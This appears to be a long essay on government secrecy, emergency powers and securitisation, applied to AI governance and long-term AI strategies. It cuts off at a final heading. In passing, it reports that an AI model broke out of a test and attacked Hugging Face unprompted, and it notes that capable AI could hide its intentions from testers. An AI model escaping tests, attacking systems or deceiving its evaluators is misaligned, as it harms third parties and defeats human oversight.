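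Sidgwick thought moralists could safely call celibacy permissible, even though universal celibacy would end the human race, because most people will want to marry anyway. He considered the feeling against lying more fragile because it depends on the belief that lying is wrong. He thought secrecy could make an act right, though very rarely, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. When a profession had got into the habit of breaking a moral rule, he usually favored restoring it, because people mostly relax rules for their own convenience.

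Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. Under it, a small class understands the real reasons for the rules, and everyone else follows them without knowing those reasons. Williams objected that the outlook does not value a society whose members can see how their society works. He also thought Sidgwick was deluded about what the small class would be like.

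Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick's view that an act can be right if done secretly even when it would be wrong if done openly. In one example, a general secretly pardons a deserter who has two small children. The army would be weaker if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, but if the pardon stays secret, the children keep their father and the army loses nothing. In another, an officer trains a few carefully chosen people to break terrorists psychologically and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. They argue that nobody can dismiss these cases by defining morality as a public code, because whether morality must be public is itself a moral question. They also point out that anyone who would break a rule to prevent a disaster may have to do so secretly if exposure would also cause a disaster.

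Singer answered Williams in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, reprinted in Bet On It's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. He agreed that the colonial rulers' belief in their own superiority was objectionable, but said that secret morality does not require it. The general, for instance, does not have to look down on his soldiers.

That answers the charge of contempt, but not Cholbi's objection in *What's wrong with esoteric morality* (2021). A moral theory that imposes burdens must justify them to the people who bear them, partly because those people know best what the burdens are like. A theory that has to be kept from them cannot provide that justification. Officials face the same problem when they estimate in secret how much liberty people will lose under an exception, because they hear nothing from those people.

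The general's case also depends on perfect secrecy and sound judgement, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer assume in their example. A real general would not know how many other generals were pardoning deserters, because each would keep his own pardons secret. If a hundred were doing it, the soldiers would soon find out. The philosopher Brad Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), that de Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

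When Walker asked for a historical example of a noble lie that had worked, Singer could not think of one on the spot. He cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq as one that went badly wrong, because he believes some of its planners knew Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Walker's own example was American health advice early in the pandemic that masks did not work. The advice may have been meant to save masks for medical staff, and it damaged trust. Walker admitted that we may never hear about the lies that succeed. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often secrecy works, but they also give officials little evidence that another lie would succeed.

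### Deciding openly what to keep secret

Some policies fail if everyone knows about them, but citizens cannot hold officials responsible for policies they have never heard of. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed that a government may keep a secret if the decision to keep secrets of that kind is made openly. For example, a legislature does not need to know any informants' names to debate in public whether the police may conceal them.

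Freedom-of-information laws work like this, because they list the grounds on which officials may refuse to release a document. Sometimes even confirming that a document exists would reveal too much, so American agencies may give a "Glomar response", refusing to say whether they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as defensible if the public has debated the permitted grounds and someone checks how agencies use them. People then know the government is withholding something, but not what. Thompson's proposal would not allow a secret that nobody outside the government suspects.

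A government can follow the proposal in form and still defeat its purpose. In 2001, the US Congress openly passed a law that let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism. From 2006, a court that met in secret accepted that the law covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Citizens could read the law, but they could not know how officials interpreted it until a leak in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection of these records in 2015. So the government has to publish its interpretation of a law as well as the text. It also helps if the people who check individual secrets hear from someone other than the officials who want to keep them.

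### Whether to write exceptions down in advance

Thompson's approach requires someone to write down beforehand what officials may hide. It is harder to decide whether a society should also write down beforehand which of its principles officials may violate. American lawyers argued about an extreme version of this question after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz expected officials to torture a suspect who knew where a bomb was hidden, whatever the law said. He would have preferred that they didn't, but if they were going to, he wanted them to get a "torture warrant" first. In *Tortured Reasoning*, he wrote that the aim was to minimise torture and make someone publicly accountable for it. According to WQCS's *Rules Should Govern Torture, Dershowitz Says* (2006), he thought a president who considered torture essential should have to sign the warrant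 and take responsibility for breaking the law. Accepting only written orders would leave both leaders and their subordinates without an excuse. According to a HuffPost commentary, when leaders instead authorise abuse with "a wink and nod", their subordinates have no clear limits and the leaders can deny everything.

Some critics rejected any procedure for torture. The ACLU's *Targeted Killing and Courts* says the organisation opposed torture warrants because it opposes all torture, not because it objects to judges supervising officials. The Ethical Spectacle's *Alan Dershowitz's Tortuous Torturous Argument* argues that Dershowitz assumed torture was inevitable and so left only the procedure to discuss. Others thought a warrant would weaken the sense of responsibility Dershowitz wanted to strengthen. The Nation's *The Torturer's Apprentice* observes that it would move the burden from the individual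 official to the courts. Elaine Scarry, in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, argues that the warrant would remove the prohibition in every case it covered.

The critics' most general argument is that a written exception becomes normal practice. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska applies it to threshold deontology in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Once officials may break a principle above some threshold, each unforeseen threat gives them a reason to lower it. She cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who asks us to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law and then imagine one that is not on the list. The government will claim that this emergency justifies suspending the list. Tushnet concludes that limited emergency power is really unlimited. But a government willing to ignore the list could also ignore an absolute prohibition,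 so his argument does not show that having no list is safer.

The critics have better support from past cases. British ministers may veto the release of documents in "exceptional circumstances". After they vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the invasion of Iraq, the official who oversees the freedom-of-information law warned that requests for such minutes would, by definition, always count as exceptional. In 1987, an official Israeli commission approved "moderate physical pressure" on terrorism suspects. It published the principle but listed the permitted methods in a secret annex. By 1998, the human-rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing about 85% of the Palestinians it interrogated. Israel's Supreme Court banned the methods the following year, but interrogators could still plead necessity if prosecuted.

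Dershowitz could correctly reply that Israel never tried his proposal, which required a separate warrant for each prisoner and a named person to answer for it. But written approval does not guarantee accountability, and it can protect officials from it. In 2002, the US Justice Department approved the CIA's harsh interrogation methods in secret memos. After the public learned of the memos, the government declined to prosecute interrogators who had followed them in good faith.

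Mokrosinska thinks no rule can authorise a state in advance to violate its fundamental principles. At most, the state can later gain what the philosopher David Owen calls vindication, where the community looks back and still thinks the act was wrong but does not regret it. Vindication, like Gross's open law-breaking, suits a single desperate act that everyone can examine afterwards.

It suits a dangerous technology much less well. If a government stopped someone from releasing an engineered virus, it might never be able to publish how the virus worked, so the public could not judge whether the danger had been real. Most measures against such a technology would also be continuing programmes of inspections, searches and restrictions, and the officials running them would need instructions from the start. A legislature can publish those instructions without revealing how to make the virus. For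 most measures, then, Dershowitz's side has the better argument. The critics are still right about torture and the few other acts that an absolutist would never permit, because a legal procedure for them does harm even if nobody uses it. They are also right that officials will tend to use a written power more and more, so the law should make each authorisation expire and require the government to publish how often it has used the power.

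### A working rule

A government may hide details that would help someone cause the harm, defeat a lawful operation or find a confidential source. These include weapon designs, unfixed flaws in AI models, inspection times and informants' names. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller used research into a new weapon as his example of legitimate secrecy, and *The Many Faces of Secrecy* suggests he may have been thinking of the Manhattan Project.

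A government may not hide four other things:

- *The principle it is setting aside*, including what officials may now do to people. The phrase "moderate physical pressure" told Israelis almost nothing about this.
- *The ground*, meaning the danger and the reason why ordinary law cannot deal with it.
- *The authority*, meaning who made the decision, under what law, and who can overrule it.
- *The end date*.

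Someone independent, such as a judge or a legislative committee, should see the hidden details and confirm that they support the public explanation. Keeping some details secret while publishing the explanation works because attackers and citizens usually need different information. For example, publishing that an order expires in ninety days doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but it lets citizens check whether the government ends the order when it said it would.

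The two kinds of information sometimes overlap. In Bostrom's story of the home-made nuclear bomb, a ban on batteries would reveal part of the method, and announcing that an easy weapon existed would prompt people to look for it. A government in that position could say only that the danger is a cheap means of mass killing, and withhold the rest until a fixed date unless a judge agreed to a longer delay. Few governments could honestly justify such secrecy about AI at present, because the main fears about it are already public.

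### Two strategy memos

Suppose officials at a national AI agency discover that a popular AI model will give a beginner workable instructions for making a lethal virus if the request is worded in a certain way. In a memo to their minister, they propose to shut the model down without notice and, for ninety days, to conduct warrantless searches of the computers of everyone who has asked it about biology. To prevent panic, they would tell the public that the model had a technical fault.

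The agency may hide the wording, the name of the virus and the identity of the person who reported the problem. It may also hide the time of the shutdown until it happens, because a warning would let people save the instructions first, which they have no good reason to do. But it must announce that it is searching computers without warrants, that it fears a biological weapon, which minister approved the searches under which law, and when they will end. The story about a technical fault is therefore unacceptable. It might prevent some panic, but if people found out it was false, they would be less likely to believe the next warning. An honest announcement would also expose the memo's main weakness. The company's records would probably show which users had received the instructions, so a judge could issue warrants for those users, and the agency would not need to search the computers of thousands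 of biology students.

In the other memo, advisers tell a president that a rival state will have a decisive lead in AI within a year. They propose a classified order that would put the leading AI companies under a defence office, stop courts from hearing the companies' complaints, and pay for the work with money the legislature had approved for something else. The order would last "until our lead is secure". The advisers recommend keeping it secret because otherwise the legislature would refuse and the rival would speed up.

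The president may hide the models, the chip designs, the security arrangements and the spies who supplied the estimate. The order must be public and have a real end date, since otherwise the same advisers would decide when the lead was secure. The legislature's likely refusal does not justify secrecy, because legislators are entitled to refuse. The rival's reaction is a more serious worry. But if the aim is to dominate the rival, it has good reason to resist, like the countries in Kant's example that attack a growing neighbour. If the aim is only defence, publishing the project's limits might make the rival less afraid. The rival would probably discover so large a project anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep the president's own citizens from finding out.

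## Finding illiberal assumptions in strategies for safety or competition

The two memos were easy to judge because their authors said what officials should do. Strategies for dealing with a transformative technology are usually vaguer. An author describes a goal, such as a world in which nobody builds dangerous AI, without yet saying how to achieve it. If the goal can be achieved only by making an exception to liberal principles, readers who accept the goal have also accepted the exception, although nobody has argued for it.

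Someone can write an illiberal assumption into a strategy without being dishonest, because nobody can draft every law for the next century. "Humanity should wait until it is ready" sounds harmless, but it doesn't specify what would happen to people who refused to wait. A single word can also introduce an exception, since people may stop asking whether the legislature should vote on a policy once officials call it a matter of security.

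### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

Securitisation theory describes how that happens. Its best-known version comes from the Copenhagen School, whose members Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book. In their account, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, usually the nation. An audience, which may be voters, a legislature or a few senior officials, then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, leaders gain support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase from the book that E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes. Officials can then act quickly and with less debate, and people may stop treating doubts about the danger as legitimate. E-International Relations notes that the school generally regards this as a failure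 of normal politics. A danger may be much worse for some people than for others, so E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* recommends asking whose security a leader has in mind.

The size of a danger does not determine whether governments handle it through ordinary politics. Terrorists killed about 5,300 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, while road accidents were killing about 150,000 a year in just 56 countries. Governments used traffic law to reduce road deaths, but several responded to terrorism by detaining people without trial.

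*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It predicts that leaders will find it easiest to securitise dangers that people have never experienced, because nothing in people's own lives contradicts what the leaders say. Most of the disasters people fear from a new technology are of this kind. But people with no experience of a danger also find it hard to recognise a true warning, so their easy acceptance of a warning is not evidence that it was false.

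Alarming language does not always lead to exceptional measures. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms appear near one another in official documents on AI from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European Union's documents, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. EU officials describe AI as a threat to fundamental rights, yet they deal with it mainly through ordinary regulation, by certifying products. Word counts don't show how officials behave, and one of the American documents was an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

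### Six signs of a hidden exception

A reader can look for six things in a strategy:

- *The author does not say who would enforce the plan.* The philosopher William MacAskill hopes society will reach a "viatopia", a condition from which it can find its way to a very good future. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, he wants the institutions of a viatopia to be stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned". Somebody would have to stop people from overturning them, and he does not say who.
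- *The author treats the destination as settled.* Toby Ord writes that humanity must first make itself safe from extinction: "This is the task of our time. The rest can wait." The reviewer who quotes this in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice* replies that several ethical debates cannot wait. How much liberty to give up for safety is surely one of them.
- *The author identifies the good side by its name and not by the checks on it.* Some advocates of military AI say it will allow "democracies to maintain the lead", a phrase quoted by Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. A country can hold elections and still leave a handful of officials in sole control of its AI. (Amodei's coalition of democracies does better here, because members would have to adopt safeguards.)
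- *The emergency has no end condition.* Yudkowsky demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" ban on large training runs, as *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recalls. Nobody could tell from that phrase what would have to happen before training resumed.
- *The author leaves foreigners or dissenters out of the count.* Goldstein and Salib discuss a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which imagines "a large majority of the world's economic and military powers" creating an institution strong enough to preserve a set of values. Weak countries and the outvoted minority would have to live under it too.
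- *Experts or firms get the last word.* One reader of MacAskill's essay asked whether a safe superintelligence would be "vastly more suited to answering these difficult questions than us humans". Perhaps it would, but being the best adviser does not give anyone the right to decide.

### Faint-hearted liberalism

Goldstein and Salib's August 2026 paper is the most detailed search for illiberal assumptions in long-term plans. They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether each would still hold in a future with superhuman AI, enormous growth and settlements in space.

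Goldstein and Salib think most arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after a transformative technology arrives. Markets reveal knowledge that people cannot put into words, because buyers show what they want only when they face real prices. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and voters need only notice that things are going badly to do so. Goldstein and Salib expect peaceful removal to matter more in future, since a dictator might live for centuries. A leader who needs millions of supporters also has a reason to provide roads and schools, because bribing so many people one by one would cost too much. They concede that one argument for democracy will weaken, because pooling the judgement of many voters will add less once technology makes each person's predictions accurate.

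Goldstein and Salib compare today's AI pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating capital. He concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis and would have to be replaced. Instead, democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies, and wages rose far above the level of his day. Goldstein and Salib think these pessimists likewise notice real dangers but forget that institutions will react to them.

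The comparison is useful, but the institutions reacted partly because rulers needed workers, soldiers and voters. In an interview about the paper, Goldstein and Salib accept that AGI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and an AI army would no longer need human supporters. That would weaken their argument about roads and schools.

Their first example of a "faint-heartedly" liberal plan, one that may prove less liberal than it sounds, is viatopia. MacAskill defines it formally as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib imagine a society with two strategies. In one, the small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20% chance of working, and if it works, it produces a society worth 50% of the maximum. The other strategy keeps markets and democracy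 and is certain to produce a society worth 45%. If a failed seizure of power is worth nothing, the expected values are:

seizing power: 0.20 × 50% = 10%

staying liberal: 1.00 × 45% = 45%

The liberal strategy is more than four times better on average, but 45% is below the threshold, so only the seizure of power offers any chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not certain which strategy a believer in viatopia should choose. Their worry applies to any plan that judges success by a threshold. For example, a gambler who must repay $50 by tonight may turn down a certain $45 for a one-in-five chance of $50.

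The seizure of power would need a 90% chance of success to match the liberal strategy on average. Goldstein and Salib also consider a liberal society worth only 15% of the maximum. That is still better than 10%, but the group would then need only a 30% chance of success to match the liberal strategy. Counting failure as zero may also favor the plotters, since a failed attempt could leave a tyranny worth less than zero.

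Goldstein and Salib's other example is the long reflection, which they suspect would mean blocking even modest growth, since an economy growing 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. They consider two ways to avoid this. If the reflection is just the kind of debate liberal societies have had for centuries, nobody needs to propose it. If a superintelligent AI does the reflecting, it could complete millions of years of human thought in an hour, but people might reject its conclusions. Someone would then have to force them to obey or let the AI argue its case in public like anyone else, where it might well fail to persuade them.

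The economist Robin Hanson (2021) criticised the idea more harshly in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, citing proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. He argued that small local choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, so only a very intrusive world government could prevent such changes for centuries. He added that people would grow used to a static world, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto its end for ever.

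### What the defenders can answer

MacAskill's defenders can say that the coup example relies on misreading a definition as an instruction. He defines a viatopia without telling anyone to maximise the chance of reaching one regardless of what else is lost, so a person who finds the concept useful can still choose the certain 45%. Goldstein and Salib partly concede this by saying they are unsure what the view recommends.

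In a footnote, MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so one can hold that a future reached through a dictator's seizure of power could never be among the best, however pleasant it became. But he does not require this view, and his definition does not rule out the coup for a reader who judges futures by their results alone.

He has moved away from the durations for the long reflection that Hanson mocked. He now treats it as only one possible form of viatopia, and thinks it unwise to assume that it must last long, because superintelligence could speed up the thinking. This largely answers the objection about growth, but it makes the objection about obeying an AI more pressing, since the speed would come from letting AI do most of the thinking.

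Defenders could instead narrow what the reflection forbids. Society could keep growing and changing while countries agreed by treaty to ban only a few irreversible steps, such as fixing the values of an all-powerful AI. Hanson would reply that the line between hard to reverse and impossible to reverse is unclear. That is true, but lawmakers often have to draw unclear lines.

MacAskill mentions another candidate for viatopia, Nozick's idea of a world of many communities, where people may leave freely and no community may impose its way of life on another. The aim is liberal, but somebody would still have to protect people whose communities would not let them leave.

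Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that many of MacAskill's practical proposals are liberal. He wants to guard against coups carried out with AI, give ordinary citizens access to superintelligent advisers, and extend the rule of law to space. Their charge of illiberalism is therefore fairer against his abstract ideas than against his politics.

Defenders can also criticise the alternative. In the forum discussion of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, one commenter suggested that competitive markets might be the best route to viatopia. Another pointed out that a market is efficient whenever nobody can gain without somebody else losing, even if billions of people are poor. The first commenter agreed that governments would have to redistribute wealth. MacAskill argues that solving problems one at a time does not settle whether a society should speed up AI to cure diseases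 or slow it down to gain wisdom. He is right that someone has to set priorities. Voters can do this at elections, though they will choose better if writers like MacAskill have described the options.

### Security measures that gather power

Some scholars of securitisation have found that routine decisions by officials can take an issue out of ordinary politics without any dramatic declaration. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes this happening to AI in the United States in 2026. The government began with requests that had no legal basis, telling OpenAI to hold back a series of models and stopping Anthropic from widening access to a restricted programme. When officials felt excluded from a decision, they used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Leicht thinks no sensible company will now release a leading model without asking the government first.

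An executive order then assigned the National Security Agency to define which models concern national security. Leicht expects that officials who see a model first, and have four weeks to think about it, will start finding reasons for delay. They could take longer over the tests without having to forbid anything. As more of the evidence becomes classified, the intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders cannot check this claim.

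When securitisation is gradual, officials respond at each step to a real problem, such as theft or misuse, and many people are glad that someone is acting. A critic who objects to one step looks unreasonable, and nobody votes on the steps as a whole. This makes the process harder to judge than a declared emergency, which at least gives a court or legislature a specific decision to review.

Leicht thinks the dangers officials describe are real. One of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. If a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, users can train its safeguards away. He therefore expects governments to take more control whatever anyone says, and looks for security measures that also divide power. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and whistleblowers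 to be protected. He also wants independent testers to become better than the intelligence agencies at evaluating models, so that the agencies can no longer claim to be the only experts.

These are sensible proposals, though two of the six signs appear in his own essay. He treats securitisation as inevitable, writing that "this will happen", and a reader who believes him has less reason to resist it. He also divides power only among Americans. He regrets that people elsewhere may lose access to the best models but gives them no part in the decision.

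The word "safety" can have the same effect as "security". Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that developers use it to get AI into military systems on easier terms than other equipment. They contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of risk. Starr thought that engineers should measure how likely a machine is to kill people, and that society should decide how much of that risk to accept. He considered it autocratic for experts to make that decision themselves. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit equal to the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

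Safety engineers call a system safe if it stays within an accepted limit in a particular use. AI developers often mean something looser, such as whether a model does what its makers intended. Khlaaf and Myers West call this substitution "safety revisionism". A model could pass a company's safety tests without anyone measuring how often it would mistake a school bus for a military vehicle. Supporters then defend the lower standard by pointing to the race with China, and so use the language of safety to make an argument about competition.

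Khlaaf and Myers West are right about who should set the limit. But in April 2025 they described the larger dangers of AI as speculative, which is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face the following year. They also tend to treat everyone who works on AI safety as one group with one aim. Amodei, for instance, favours military uses of AI but asks for a law that would let the government block his own company's models.

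### Pausing, winning and leaving developers alone

People find hidden assumptions more easily in plans they dislike than in plans they like. One remedy is to ask the same questions about rival plans. The table shows what each kind of plan tends to assume unless its author says otherwise.

| Question | Worldwide pause | Winning the race | Leaving developers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | Inspectors able to stop countries that refuse | The winner, who polices itself | Courts and regulators still stronger than the largest firm |
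| What is settled? | Delay is safer than progress | The winner's values should prevail | Buyers' choices lead to good results |
| Who is good? | Cautious people | Democracies | Innovators |
| When does it end? | When somebody proves AI safe | When the lead is secure | No point at which the government would step in |
| Who has no say? | People who need what AI could provide | The rival's citizens | People who bear the risks but buy nothing |
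| Who has the last word? | Safety experts | Security officials and their suppliers | The firms |

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, examines the first and fourth questions for pauses. If companies had to prove their systems safe, a pause might last for decades, because a capable AI could hide its intentions from its testers. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training needed less computing. The essay estimates that training human-level AI might eventually take only about $1 million worth of computing at 2023 prices. Inspectors who began by watching a few data centres would have to watch ordinary businesses, and then stop researchers from sharing ideas. The essay concludes that a pause of more than a few decades might require "a global police state".

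That conclusion depends on the length of the pause. Biologists agreed to stop certain genetic experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them, and the pause did not require a police state. A treaty that stopped only the largest training runs for two years, named its inspectors and lapsed unless parliaments renewed it would show few of the signs. Yudkowsky's version is far more drastic and may well appal readers, but he was open about how to enforce it. He wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

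Strategies of dominance often call for "maintaining" a lead, a task that, unlike building a weapon, is never finished. An exception to liberal principles that lasts as long as the race therefore has no end. An author could fix this by naming a result, such as a working defence against a particular kind of attack, after which the exceptional powers would lapse.

Keeping the government out of AI can itself be an exception to liberal principles, though people who favour it may not see it that way. If one firm can expose everyone to a serious danger, or can overpower the state, leaving it alone gives it undivided and unaccountable power. Goldstein and Salib are least convincing on this point. They say that if a single private company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, voters could easily take its wealth or regulate it heavily. They cite the breakup of Standard Oil in the United States, but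 Standard Oil had no army. If AI could free a ruler from needing human supporters, it could do the same for a company's owners, and a democracy would have to impose limits while it still had the power to do so.

### When the signs mislead

An unstated assumption may be true. An author who assumes that a government would have to quarantine a city may be right about the disease. Securitisation theory cannot settle this, because it explains how people come to accept something as a threat, whether or not it is one.

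*Symposium introduction* outlines the political theorist Rita Floyd's theory of just securitisation, which borrows from the ethics of war. Securitisation is just only if there is a real and sufficiently likely threat to survival, and if the thing under threat deserves protection. A political order deserves protection if it meets basic human needs. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, Floyd adds that leaders can have a duty to securitise, but they must first judge that it is the best option available. A reader who finds a hidden exception in a strategy therefore still has to ask how likely the disaster is and whether a milder measure would be enough.

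A bad plan can also show none of the signs. Bostrom described in detail who would watch the cameras in his imaginary surveillance state and whom they would send to make arrests. A scheme that no liberal could accept will pass the first question if its author is equally precise and sincerely means it.

"Illiberal" can become a slogan against regulation of any kind, much as "big government" already is. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) attacks Ord for wanting to strengthen the World Health Organization, give future generations representation in legislatures, and set up an international court to consider whether scientific experiments are safe. Countries could do all of this through ordinary laws and treaties, which they could later reverse. Representation for future generations does raise a question about equal political rights, since living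 people would have to cast the extra votes, but a larger budget for the World Health Organization does not.

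## Why exceptional powers outlast their cause, and how to end them

Exceptional powers are often harder to end than ordinary laws, because they change the people and institutions that would have to end them. The worst outcome is entrenchment, in which the powers outlast their cause until nobody can remove them. Few exceptional powers in democracies have reached that point, and some have lapsed on time.

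### How a temporary power becomes permanent

An emergency creates jobs and budgets that depend on it. In 2002, Congress responded to the September 11 attacks by merging 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security, which is still one of the largest departments in the US government. Staff who have spent ten years looking for a danger will sincerely see signs of it, and they are the experts legislators consult about whether it has passed. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy more through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and a populist style of politics than through emergency powers. If so, a government could revoke its declaration of emergency and leave most of the harm in place.

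Each use of a power also lowers resistance to the next. According to Goitein, Trump's 2019 declaration over the border wall was the first time a president used the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to get round Congress in a policy dispute. Three years later, Biden tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debt after Congress had failed to act, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump then declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. Presidents since 1981 had averaged about seven every four years, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review.

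Presidents can also put old powers to new uses. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 for the Korean War, and later presidents relied on it for the war in Vietnam (Little, 2025, *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?*). In 2025, Trump used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport 137 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. Earlier presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. *How Trump Uses Dormant Laws to Amass Power* (Ford, 2026) argues that Congress should repeal outdated laws like this one.

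Secrecy helps a power survive even when it doesn't work. Until a leak in 2013, voters didn't know that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, so they couldn't ask whether the programme was worth keeping. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme after the leak. It reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

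Some threats also have no clear end, as Ackerman said of a war on terrorism. When President Bush declared an emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he called the threat "continuing and immediate". City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* notes that every president since has extended the emergency, and Trump did so again in September 2026. A president who let it lapse would take the blame for any attack the following week and get little credit if nothing happened. A dangerous technology creates the same problem, since people will not forget how to build it.

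### How often emergencies damage democracy

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) provides the most direct evidence. They studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. They measured decline with V-Dem's expert ratings, which showed 54 cases of democracies eroding substantially or breaking down. They accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality, according to their summary of an earlier version, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy eventually collapsed in 86% of cases.

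The 75% is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how likely decline already was. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a democracy has a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year. An emergency would raise that to 3.5%, a small difference over one year. But if the emergency lasted ten years, the chance of decline over that period would rise from 18% to 30%. If emergencies cause decline, anyone estimating the risk of tyranny for the break-even rule should pay close attention to how long the emergency will last.

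States of emergency may not cause democratic decline. An insurgency can both damage a democracy and lead its government to declare an emergency, and a president who already means to weaken the courts has a reason to declare one. Controlling for a country's wealth does not remove these problems. Lührmann and Rooney recognised this in the title of their earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), since a fever is a symptom that can also make the patient worse. That version put the increase at 59%, so the estimate also depends on how researchers analyse the data.

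Whether democracy declines after a state of emergency seems to depend on what caused the emergency. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found no democratic decline associated with natural disasters in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, but emergencies that governments declared over domestic events caused by people were followed by decline. A flood visibly ends, and it rarely gives a government an excuse to arrest its opponents. An AI disaster could fit either category, because it might be an accident and still leave the government with many people to suspect.

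An expiry date on emergency powers cannot protect a democracy if the government uses the emergency to rewrite the ordinary rules. Turkey's emergency after the failed coup of 2016 lasted only two years, but in that time the government purged judges and civil servants, closed media outlets and held a referendum on a new constitution with little free debate. When the emergency ended in 2018, the new constitution let President Erdoğan go on governing by decree. Case studies show how this kind of damage happens, but not how often. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines five countries where democracy had already declined, and says that many others have come through emergencies unharmed.

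### Forty-seven American emergencies

The United States has been in at least one national emergency continuously since November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property after militants took American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Going by the renewals it records, at least 47 were still in force, 24 of them more than ten years old.

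These figures make the situation look worse than it is. All but two of the 24 old emergencies involve a law that presidents use mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreigners. Goitein, whom Little interviewed, explains that the Iranian emergency persists because the sanctions began under it "and we still want to do them". Congress could have passed a permanent sanctions law instead, and many people would regard that as ordinary foreign policy. But routine renewal also preserves powers that affect Americans. The emergency over the 2001 attacks still lets a president call up military reservists and keep soldiers in service past the end of their terms. Presidents were also still renewing an emergency over Iraq in 2026, even though President Obama had ended its substantive provisions in 2014.

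Some emergencies did end promptly. President Bush revoked one over Hurricane Katrina after two months, and nobody renewed the one Obama declared over swine flu in 2009.

### What happened to pandemic powers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies took some of the broadest powers they have ever used in peacetime, and most later gave up most of them. Britain's Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in four days in March 2020, had a two-year limit and required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. The government dropped some powers early and let most of the remaining temporary ones expire in March 2022. In the United States, Congress ended the national emergency in April 2023. By then, the Supreme Court had already blocked the Biden administration's extension of a ban on evictions and its vaccination rule for large employers.

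Governments kept other pandemic powers for longer or changed their purpose. From March 2020, the US government used a public health law to expel migrants at the border without hearing their asylum claims. The expulsions continued until May 2023, long after most Americans had gone back to normal life. Hungary's government declared an emergency over migration in 2015 and later added another over the pandemic. When the pandemic emergency ended in 2022, the government declared one over the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute finds that these emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis.

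One likely reason for the difference is that lockdowns affected nearly every voter, so politicians gained by lifting them, while the expelled migrants could not vote. Anyone could also follow daily figures on the disease, which made it harder for a government to pretend nothing had changed. A secret programme to control AI would lack both advantages, because few people would feel its effects and officials would control the evidence about the danger.

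### The atomic precedent

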